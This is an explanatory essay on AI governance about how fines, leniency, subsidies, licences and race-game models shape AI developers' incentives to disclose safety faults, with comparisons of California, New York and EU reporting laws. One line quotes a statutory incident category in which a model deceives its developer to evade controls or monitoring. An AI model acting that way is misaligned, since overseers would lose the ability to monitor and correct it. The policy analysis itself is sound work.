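The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it waives the part of a penalty that is based on a violation's seriousness if the company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, independently of any inspection or investigation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so leniency does not make the violation profitable.

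The agency described the policy's record as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) tested that claim by comparing the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency's ordinary enforcement detected. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Self-reported cases were more likely than detected ones to concern failures to file reports and less likely to concern emissions.

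The disclosure condition predicts this pattern. A missing form costs little to fix, while excess emissions may require new equipment. If the detection probability is 20% and the fine is 300, companies will disclose violations that cost up to 75 to correct and conceal the more expensive ones. A more innocent explanation is that companies careful enough to audit themselves have few serious violations to find. Either way, the number of reports is a poor measure of how well a leniency policy works. An overseer of AI developers may receive hundreds of reports about trivial faults and still not hear about the serious ones.

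Companies that report their own violations may behave better than those that don't. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated self-reports as a sign that a company was policing itself, and shifted enforcement towards companies that had not reported. It also found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average.

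In an earlier version of the work, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among facilities with a history of problems. Companies also chose whether to take part, so some may have been improving already. If the same pattern holds for AI, an overseer could reasonably reward disclosure with lighter supervision when a developer has a good record, but would take more of a risk with a developer that has a bad one.

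The evidence is mixed on whether companies report because they fear detection. The same two researchers had found that companies were more likely to come forward when they feared discovery, and that regulators had to spend heavily on enforcement to get companies to participate. Other research found no link between use of the policy and inspections or enforcement actions, but found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

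Aviation regulators protect individuals who report, as well as companies. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to confidentially report unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, but NASA runs the reporting system and removes names before it shares what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, a pilot who reported it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, provided it was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

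The system has collected a very large number of reports, many of them about near misses that no inspector would have seen. But people choose what to report, so the reports cannot show how common a problem is or how many accidents the system has prevented. A pilot who admits a small mistake also has much less to lose than a company that may have to withdraw its main product. The system is therefore a better precedent for a developer's staff reporting near misses than for a company disclosing a dangerous capability.

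### When developers think the risk is small

A government might try to avoid the problem of detection by charging developers for any harm their systems cause. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. In principle, a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will take as much care as society wants.

The argument fails if the developer and the government disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer would earn 50 by releasing a model, and the model would do 1,000 of damage to other people if things went badly. The government thinks there is a 10% chance of this, so it expects damage of 100 and wants the developer not to release it. The developer thinks the chance is 1%, so it expects to be charged 10 and releases the model. If it believed the risk was zero, no charge for actual damage would affect its decision.

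Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer decides how many people may use a new AI system in a first period, learns from the outcome, and then decides whether to release the system to everyone. A limited first release serves as a test. The developer is more optimistic than the public about harm to others, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic it is. The model does not include a choice between disclosing and concealing information.

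If everyone has the same beliefs, charging developers for the actual harm they cause leads to the ideal amount of testing and the right decision about release. If developers are more optimistic than the public, they expect to pay too little, so they release systems that the public would want them to withhold.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. This solves part of the problem, since the developer has to pay even if it thinks harm is unlikely. But an optimistic developer also tends to test on too many people, because it expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release. To correct for this, the regulator would have to set a higher charge for more optimistic developers, which requires knowing how optimistic each one is. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

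A tax at a single rate can still produce the right decision about full release, because the regulator can set it at zero for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one. But it cannot produce the right amount of testing, because the same rate applies to developers with different beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues show that direct regulation does better. Without needing to know what the developer believes, the regulator decides whether a system needs testing, limits how many people the test may involve, and then approves or withdraws the system based on the results.

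However, they assume that everyone sees the test results. In practice, the developer may run the test and see the results first, so the quality of the regulator's decision depends on what the developer discloses. The regulator therefore still has to find out the results under mandatory testing, even though it no longer needs to know what the developer believes.

By inference, a developer's private beliefs also affect how an overseer should design a penalty for concealment. If the penalty applies only when a hidden fault causes harm, a developer that thinks harm is unlikely will expect to escape it. For example, suppose that disclosure costs 100, that a concealed fault comes to light only if it causes harm, and that the developer then bears the same 100 plus a fine of 300. A developer that sees a 50% chance of harm expects to lose 200 by concealing, so it will disclose. A developer that sees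 a 10% chance expects to lose only 40, so it will conceal. Audits that can find the fault before it causes harm make the developer's estimate of the danger less important, because the developer must then consider whether the overseer will find the evidence.

Charging a developer for harm also cannot recover more than the developer owns, and some of the disasters that worry governments would cost more than that.

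### Making unsafe developers stay away

An overseer could also design rules under which developers with unsafe systems prefer not to enter the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, model a regulator that cannot see inside a provider's system and must judge it from a limited number of test results. The provider, which knows how good its system is, decides whether to pay a fee to enter the market and, if so, which licence to take. Each licence caps the price the provider may charge, based on the test results.

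Suppose the fee is 10, and a licence lets a provider earn 20 if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a compliant system has an 80% chance of passing, so it expects to earn 16 and enters. A provider with a non-compliant system has a 40% chance, so it expects to earn 8 and stays out. The fee therefore deters the non-compliant provider without the regulator needing to know which providers comply.

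Singh and colleagues prove when a regulator can design licences that keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one. This is possible if and only if the possible patterns of test results from non-compliant systems form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that patterns exactly on the borderline count as non-compliant.

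Many sensible rules fail this test. For example, a rule might allow a system to comply with fewer than 10% of dangerous requests about biology and fewer than 10% of those about hacking. If one model complies with none of the biology requests and 16% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, each breaks the rule. But a provider that sends every request to one of the two models at random will comply with 8% in each field and pass, without improving either model.

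The regulator could tighten its licences until such mixtures were unprofitable, but that would also exclude a provider whose single model complied with 8% of requests in each field, because the test results would look the same. A limit on the average across both fields would avoid this problem, but developers could then offset a serious weakness in one field with a good result in the other. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists in general are vulnerable, since a system that fails any one item is non-compliant.

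In the model, developers choose whether to enter the market, not whether to disclose information. A developer that stays out reveals that it expects to do badly, but the regulator does not learn what is wrong with its system. The result also depends on providers acting rationally and knowing how their systems are likely to perform in the tests. Developers of new AI models may not know this.

### What the law requires

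Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have mostly chosen a more direct approach, requiring developers to report and fining those that do not. California's requirements come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

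Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the code's commitment on serious incidents as the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

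| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers must report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, under the same definition | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **To whom** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
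| **How fast** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

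The two state laws apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The fines for failing to report apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions.

The states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

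- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

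Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. Near misses, failed safeguards and dangerous capabilities found in testing do not usually count as incidents.

The states also receive some of this information in other ways. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send summaries of any such assessments of models they use internally to the state, by default every three months. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the states' public records laws, so developers can make these disclosures in confidence.

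The EU's duty covers more. Under the code, a developer has 2 days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in by AI agents could therefore be reportable in the EU even if nobody was hurt. Article 73 of the Act contains a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

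The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, which gives the developer some reason to investigate slowly. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "reasonable belief" condition makes it harder to put off a conclusion. Neither law can set a deadline for reporting facts that a developer never looked for.

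AI developers in the United States had no general federal duty to disclose safety-relevant information as of 16 September 2026, according to an explainer from the broadcaster CNA. A company that found alarming behaviour in testing might have no clear obligation to tell anyone, unless the episode also involved something like a data breach, harm to consumers or a material effect on investors. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

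Members of Congress had proposed broader duties. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and another proposal would let the Commerce Department seek evidence that companies were taking precautions. On 10 November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still described the federal government as working through these questions, and noted that Illinois as well as New York had followed California's approach. It also urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

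### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer 100 million dollars or euros, and ignore payments and lost trust for now. The maximum fines then imply the following thresholds:

| Maximum fine | Detection probability needed for disclosure to pay |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 99% |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 97% |
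| €15 million (EU, small developer) | 87% |
| €300 million (EU, developer with a turnover of €10 billion) | 25% |

The American fines barely affect the decision. If the detection probability is 50%, a $1 million fine would persuade a developer to disclose only if disclosure cost it $1 million or less. A single episode may involve several violations, such as an unreported incident and a misleading statement about it, but a developer would need to commit 300 violations in California for its fines to match the EU's fine in this example.

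New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Before the change, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million, and a later one $30 million. The original fines would have lowered the required probability that concealment fails to 91% for a first violation and 77% for later ones. That would have been an improvement, but the fines would still have been too small unless concealment was likely to fail.

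The EU's fine works better for large developers because it grows with the company. Das and colleagues mention a stronger version from another field, Chinese export control, where the authority fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an illegal export. If an AI overseer could set a fine at five times the cost of disclosure, the required probability would be 17% however large that cost was, and at ten times it would be 9%. But the overseer would have to estimate the cost of disclosure, which the developer knows better and could understate.

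These calculations use maximum fines, but a developer may expect to pay less. Under the AI Act, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider a company's commitments under the code. In California and New York, only the attorney general can seek the fines for failing to report, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. Neither state law provides a lower fine for a developer that conceals an incident and later reports it. A developer that has missed its deadline therefore has little to gain from reporting late, unless it expects prosecutors or courts to be lenient anyway.

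Small fines can still matter if breaking the law has other consequences for a developer. A duty to report makes silence an offence, and a lawsuit by the attorney general could cost a developer far more in lost trust than in fines. If that loss were $200 million, the required probability of detection would fall from 99% to 33%, even with a fine of $1 million. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers or violations, which may make detection more likely.

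Audits, fines and leniency don't help much when the information falls outside the legal definitions. A developer usually faces no fine for failing to report a near miss, and customers may not blame it for withholding something it had no duty to reveal. With no fine, no payment and no loss of trust, the required probability is 100%, whatever the cost of disclosure. New York's new office can require further information, so it could bring some of these cases within the law without a new statute.

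## Do subsidies work better than sanctions?

An overseer whose fines are too small to matter can pay developers to disclose instead. With a disclosure cost of 100 and a fine of 1, as in the earlier example, a developer discloses only if it is 99% sure that the fault would come out anyway. If the overseer pays it 40 for coming forward, disclosure costs only 60, and a probability of 60/101, or 59%, is enough. Without the payment, the overseer would have to raise the fine from 1 to about 68 to get the same result. (These amounts are invented.)

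The fine has to be larger than the payment because the developer pays the fine only if the fault comes to light, but receives the payment for certain. If there is no existing fine or loss of trust, the overseer needs either a payment of $D(1-p)$ or a fine of $D(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of detection. With $D = 100$, a detection probability of 50% requires a payment of 50 or a fine of 100, and a probability of 10% requires a payment of 90 or a fine of 900. If the fault would never come to light without disclosure, no fine is large enough.

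Payments have two drawbacks. The overseer has to pay every developer that discloses, including those that would have disclosed anyway, whereas nobody pays a fine if the threat of it persuades every developer to disclose. Payments also weaken the incentive to prevent faults, as generous leniency does. In the example, a payment above 100 would make it profitable to have faults or to invent them.

### What an overseer could pay for

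Besides money, an overseer could offer free testing, computing time or faster approval. Free testing removes one reason for a developer to stay ignorant, but a bad result still hurts the developer as much as before, so the overseer would have to insist on seeing the results.

Some governments already help developers with computing power, through programmes such as the EU's AI Factories and a Japanese government programme (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). An overseer could make such help conditional on disclosure. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, made a similar suggestion for safety in general, in which an institution could give compliant teams generous access to a shared pool of AI knowledge and tools, and exclude the others.

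Faster approval is an incentive only for developers that need approval. It is also an awkward reward for disclosing a serious fault, because the overseer then has good reason to take longer. The overseer could promise a quick review, but not a favourable one.

Any subsidy fails if the overseer pays developers for filing a report whether or not it is true. Suppose every developer that files a safety report gets 40. A developer that admits its fault gets 40 and loses 100. A developer that reports no faults also gets 40, and loses 101 if the fault comes to light. Because both get the 40, the subsidy doesn't affect the choice between admitting the fault and hiding it, and the required probability of detection goes back up to 99%. If a developer has to repay the 40 when a false report comes to light, the required probability falls to 71%, because the repayment works like a larger fine. To lower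 it to 59%, the overseer must pay only for true reports of faults, which means checking them first.

A flat payment also attracts trivial reports. If the payment is 40, developers profit from reporting any fault that costs them less than 40 to disclose, so they would report those first, much as American companies reported missing forms to the EPA. Han and colleagues point out that, in evolutionary models of cooperation, incentives need to grow with the seriousness of a violation or the merit of good conduct. If the same holds for disclosure, an overseer should pay more for reports of serious faults.

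Subsidies can also displace money that companies would have spent anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies. It covers how much the provider and its customers invest in safety, but not whether they disclose information. In a made-up example, the customers want 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 60, so the customers add the other 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the customers add only 20, and the total is still 100. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only if the customers have stopped investing. Otherwise, the government has to subsidise the customers to raise it. Similarly, a developer could cut its own testing budget if an overseer pays for its tests.

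Tsoy finds that audits, fines and well-aimed subsidies all increase investment in safety. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies increase profits but need public money. However, Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the main advantage of subsidies, that they work even when detection is unlikely. It also covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

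Paying for safety work may reduce catastrophic risk much less than slowing AI development would. In Gan's illustrative calibration, racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe when they use 5% of their computing power for safety. Making every lab use 25% lowers this to about 54%, while limiting all labs to the same maximum share for capability research lowers it to about 4%.

### The AI race model

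The best-known evolutionary comparison of rewards and sanctions builds on the AI race model from *To regulate or not*, in which developers choose whether to be safe, not whether to disclose.

Two developers compete over a number of rounds, $W$. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost $c$ and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, $s$. They share the round's market earnings, $b$, in proportion to their speeds. With $b$ at 4, $c$ at 1 and $s$ at 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round:

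| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | $b/2 - c = 1$ | $b/(s+1) - c = 0.6$ |
| **Developer is unsafe** | $sb/(s+1) = 2.4$ | $b/2 = 2$ |

The first developer to complete $W$ steps also wins a prize, $B$, and developers that finish together share it. Let $B$ be 10,000 and $W$ be 100. Two safe developers each get half the prize after 100 rounds, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and needs only about 67 rounds to do it, so it gets 150 per round. Two unsafe developers get 75 each. But a developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability $p_r$, the risk of a disaster. Over the whole race, the average payoffs per round are:

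| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | $51$ | $0.6$ |
| **Developer is unsafe** | $152.4\,(1-p_r)$ | $77\,(1-p_r)$ |

If the disaster risk is 60%, two safe developers get 51 each and two unsafe ones get 30.8 each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 61. Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, even though both would get more if both were safe.

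The modellers predict which strategy will spread by imitation by checking which one is risk-dominant. In a large population, this is the strategy that does better on average against a rival equally likely to use either one. It is more likely to spread from a single newcomer through a population using the other strategy than the other way round. At a disaster risk of 60%, adding each strategy's payoffs against the two kinds of rival gives 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 for safety and 61 + 30.8 = 91.8 for unsafe development, so unsafe development spreads.

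When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two thresholds follow. Developers are better off if all are safe when $p_r > 1 - 1/s$, but imitation selects safety only when $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. For $s = 1.5$, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78:

| Disaster risk | Developers are better off if all are | Imitation selects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% ("innovation zone") | Unsafe | Unsafe development |
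| 33% to 78% ("dilemma zone") | Safe | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% ("compliance zone") | Safe | Safe development |

*To regulate or not* concludes that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone and could do harm in the innovation zone. But the model includes only the developers' payoffs, not harm to anyone else. At a disaster risk of 20%, for example, unsafe developers get 61.6 each and safe ones get 51. If a disaster also caused the public a loss of more than 53 per developer per round, unsafe development would do more harm than good even at this low risk. For a technology that could harm many people outside the industry, the innovation zone may be very small.

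Detection makes almost no difference in a short race. In the full version of the model, an unsafe developer that is found out in any round earns nothing for that round, but it loses at most 2.4 and can still win the prize.

Detection matters much more in a long race. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. The payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) then imply that, without detection, imitation favors safety only when the disaster risk is above 64%. If overseers catch unsafe developers half the time, imitation favors safety at any disaster risk, even below 33%, where developers would earn more if all were unsafe.

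An experiment with more than 300 people gives some reason to doubt that real competitors respond to risk as the thresholds predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players raced with the same speed advantage of 1.5, and the experiment varied the maximum risk that an unsafe player ran. The race model would put a risk of 60% in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone, but there was no significant difference in how often players were unsafe. Exploratory analysis suggested that players were reacting to their rivals, since they were more likely to be unsafe after a rival had been. The game had its own rules, so it was not an exact test of the thresholds, but it suggests that heavier penalties may deter developers less than the formulas imply if developers are mainly reacting to one another.

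### Rewards and sanctions in the race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two strategies to the race, both for developers that always act safely. Under the first, a developer punishes a rival that was unsafe in the previous round by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Under the second, a developer rewards a safe rival by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

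They found that sanctions can work even when imposing them ruins the punisher's own chances. Suppose punishing an unsafe rival stops both developers completely, so neither wins the prize. The punisher gets −1 and its rival gets 0. Punishment is still risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone if the prize is large, because two punishers never need to punish each other and get 51 each.

Sanctions become harmful when they slow the punisher only a little and the disaster risk is low. If a sanction slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7 and its unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race. Safe development can then take over even in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. At a disaster risk of 20%, each developer would get 51 instead of 61.6.

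Rewards avoid this problem but usually reduce unsafe development less in the dilemma zone. If a reward speeds up the recipient by 0.5 more than it slows the giver, a developer that gives rewards is risk-dominant over an unsafe one when the disaster risk is above 67%, instead of 78%. If the difference is 1.5, the threshold falls to 44%. But a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better than one that gives them, so developers that give rewards remain rare. Rewards did better than sanctions only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient much more.

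Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer than sanctions while nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions may be better once the risk is clearly high. This is sensible advice for rival developers that reward and punish one another, but it is less clear that it applies to governments.

A simple extension of the model, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose a government pays every safe developer a fixed amount per round, or always fines every unsafe developer the same amount. The two policies have the same effect on imitation, because imitation depends only on the difference between the payoffs. At a disaster risk of 60%, a payment or fine of about 20 per round is enough to make safety risk-dominant, and about 50 is enough throughout the dilemma zone. Anything larger starts to suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, so subsidies can lead to over-regulation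 just as sanctions can.

A government's choice then depends more on detection and cost. If it catches only one unsafe developer in four, the fine must be four times as large. A payment of 20 per round avoids that problem, but it is about 40% of what each developer gets when all are safe. The government must also still check that the recipients are safe.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) also found that rewards and penalties have a cumulative effect. In its three-party evolutionary model, weak rewards and penalties failed to produce cooperation from any starting point tested, while strong ones together led all three parties to cooperate. One of the model's conditions for full cooperation includes the term $F(1+\alpha)$, where $F$ is a reward and $\alpha$ is a penalty coefficient. When $\alpha$ is 1, doubling $F$ has the same effect on this term as raising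 $\alpha$ to 3. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models AI users and developers, strong punishment by an institution also favours safe development, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate.

An overseer could also start with rewards and switch to sanctions later. Han and colleagues describe research on general cooperation problems in which this policy, "first carrot, then stick", established full cooperation more efficiently than either incentive alone. This may be because rewards cost more as more developers disclose, while fewer developers need to be sanctioned. If each developer that discloses is paid 40, rewarding two out of ten costs 80. Rewarding eight costs 320, and only two are left to catch and fine.

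Regulators could also save money by concentrating on the most influential developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated the race on networks in which a few developers had far more connections than the rest. Unsafe development was less common there under almost all conditions, and they suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, their simulations had at least 100 developers, and the handful that build frontier models may not form such a network.

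### Pledges with penalties for breach

A regulator that doesn't know the disaster risk could let developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which developers can pledge to be safe before the race. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks its pledge faces punishment.

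A developer can follow one of five strategies. It can pledge to be safe and keep its word, keep its word and also punish rivals that break theirs, or pledge and cheat. It can also refuse to pledge, and then be either openly unsafe or safe anyway. Developers that keep their pledges are safe with rivals that also pledge and unsafe with rivals that refuse.

With the earlier payoffs and a disaster risk of 60%, an unsafe developer got 61 against a safe rival. If it now refuses to pledge, its rival is unsafe too, and it gets only 30.8. Two developers that pledge and keep their word get 51 each, minus the cost of pledging. If that cost is small, keeping a pledge is risk-dominant over refusing one whenever 51 is greater than $77(1-p_r)$. This is the same condition under which developers are better off when all are safe, so the dilemma disappears.

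In the simulations, openly unsafe development dominated when the disaster risk was low, and safe development dominated when it was higher. Pledges therefore avoided over-regulation without giving up safety where it was needed. The results were similar whether a rival or an institution punished broken pledges. However, when punishment was weak, some developers made pledges and broke them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, lacks this kind of enforcement. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. In the commitment model, such a pledge would attract cheats. Gan's own model, in which labs choose how fast to develop, also suggests that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because the other labs slow down only partly.

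The pledges in the commitment model have two further weaknesses. Developers deter refusal by threatening to be unsafe themselves, which the public might reasonably regard as worse than the original problem. The model also assumes that others can see a breach and punish it. Gan reports that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that agreements to slow down are harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A pledge to develop safely may therefore depend on disclosure to reveal breaches.

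### Subsidising computing power

Rewarding a developer with computing power may also change how dangerous the race between developers is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer is more likely to win if it performs better relative to its rivals. In the model, developers do not choose whether to disclose, and they get cheaper computing power unconditionally.

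A developer's performance $p$ and safety $s$ (here not a detection probability or a speed) are:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power used for performance and safety, and $s$ is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. $A$ and $B$ are the developer's productivity in safety and performance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves.

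Cheaper computing power for everyone can make a disaster more likely. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds of safety improve by 19%. If $\theta$ is 1.5, they worsen by 16%, because the more powerful system is harder to control. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

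Subsidising a single developer can also backfire, since a moderate subsidy reduces safety unless $\theta$ is low. A very large subsidy increases safety, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. As its computing power becomes almost free, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. This result assumes that the developer wants better performance only to win, and it may not hold if the developer also values having advanced AI sooner. A government may also have other reasons not to give one company such a large advantage.

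Jensen and colleagues find that a government should subsidise the developer that cares most about safety, rather than its competitor, if two conditions hold: the safety-focused developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the competitor does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the developers' beliefs are closer, this subsidy often reduces safety. The competitor may cut corners to keep up, and the subsidised developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety.

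If the more cautious developer is the one that expects a disaster to be worse, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer. The subsidy eases the pressure on the developer most tempted to cut corners, while its cautious rival is less willing to sacrifice safety to compete. These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and have not been proved.

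An overseer that rewards disclosure with computing power would also be deciding which developer gets ahead. Cash carries a similar risk because developers can spend it on computing power. This suggests that subsidies restricted to testing or repairs are less likely to intensify the race between developers, although even these may free up money for other things.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that later work could study contracts that give developers cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. They also leave to later work the case where developers hide their true preferences from whoever sets the price.

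### Applying the race results to disclosure

To apply the race model to disclosure, "safe" has to mean disclosing and "unsafe" concealing. The model then fits only if concealment makes a developer faster, which is plausible if disclosure leads to delays and repairs. The developer must also risk losing everything by concealing. Concealment does not cause a disaster by itself, so $p_r$ has to represent the chance that the hidden information comes out and ruins the developer. No fine in the American or European laws is nearly large enough to do that.

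Suppose concealment makes a developer only 10% faster, so $s$ is 1.1. Developers would then be better off if all disclosed whenever the chance of ruin was above 9%, but imitation would select concealment until that chance reached 70%. The gap is wide because even a slightly faster developer always wins the whole prize. If luck also mattered, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small speed advantage would be worth much less and the gap would narrow.

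In Han and colleagues' work, rewards and sanctions change a developer's speed. The closest equivalents for an overseer are a quicker review for developers that disclose and a delayed release for those caught concealing. If being first is worth billions, a delay could deter a developer that would hardly notice a fine of $1 million. Over-regulation here would mean forcing developers to disclose faults too trivial to be worth the trouble, or information that would do harm if it leaked.

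In these models, developers see what a rival did in the previous round and reward or punish it. That assumption is the hardest to apply to disclosure, because developers could not see a rival's successful concealment. Rewards and sanctions for disclosure therefore depend on someone outside the developer being able and willing to find out what it knows.

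## What makes an overseer look closely?

In the small game between a developer and an overseer, the overseer lost 6 whenever a fault stayed hidden, because it was responsible for the public's safety. Real overseers may lose much less. An auditor still collects its fee if it misses a fault, and if it searches thoroughly, it spends more on staff and tests and may lose the client.

### Two ways to pay a private regulator

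Bova and colleagues examine what makes an overseer look closely in their extension of the AI race model, in which every AI company has to engage a licensed private regulator. A regulator can invest in good detection, which costs it 1 and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main simulations, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. A regulator slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

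Companies see whether their regulator has invested, then choose how to behave. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if its regulator has invested.

If the government pays nothing, no regulator invests. A flat payment doesn't help, because the government can't tell careful regulators from careless ones and both get the same money. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two schemes that depend on results. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator by default, but the government takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch a company that was unsafe. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator earns the following:

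| Companies are | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The −0.57 arises because each race has two companies. If both are unsafe, the regulator keeps its payment only by catching both, which happens 36% of the time.

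### Why bounties undermine themselves

A bounty looks efficient, since the government pays only for unsafe companies that regulators actually catch. But a bounty of 1.2 attracts no investment even if every company is unsafe, because a regulator that invests spends 1 and earns 0.72 on average. A larger bounty fails as well, for a different reason. Suppose the government raises it to 3:

1. At first, every company is unsafe. A regulator that invests makes a profit of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8, so regulators invest.
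2. Companies see the investment and become safe.
3. Regulators have nobody left to catch. They earn no bounties and still pay 1 for good detection.
4. Regulators stop investing, and companies see this and become unsafe again.

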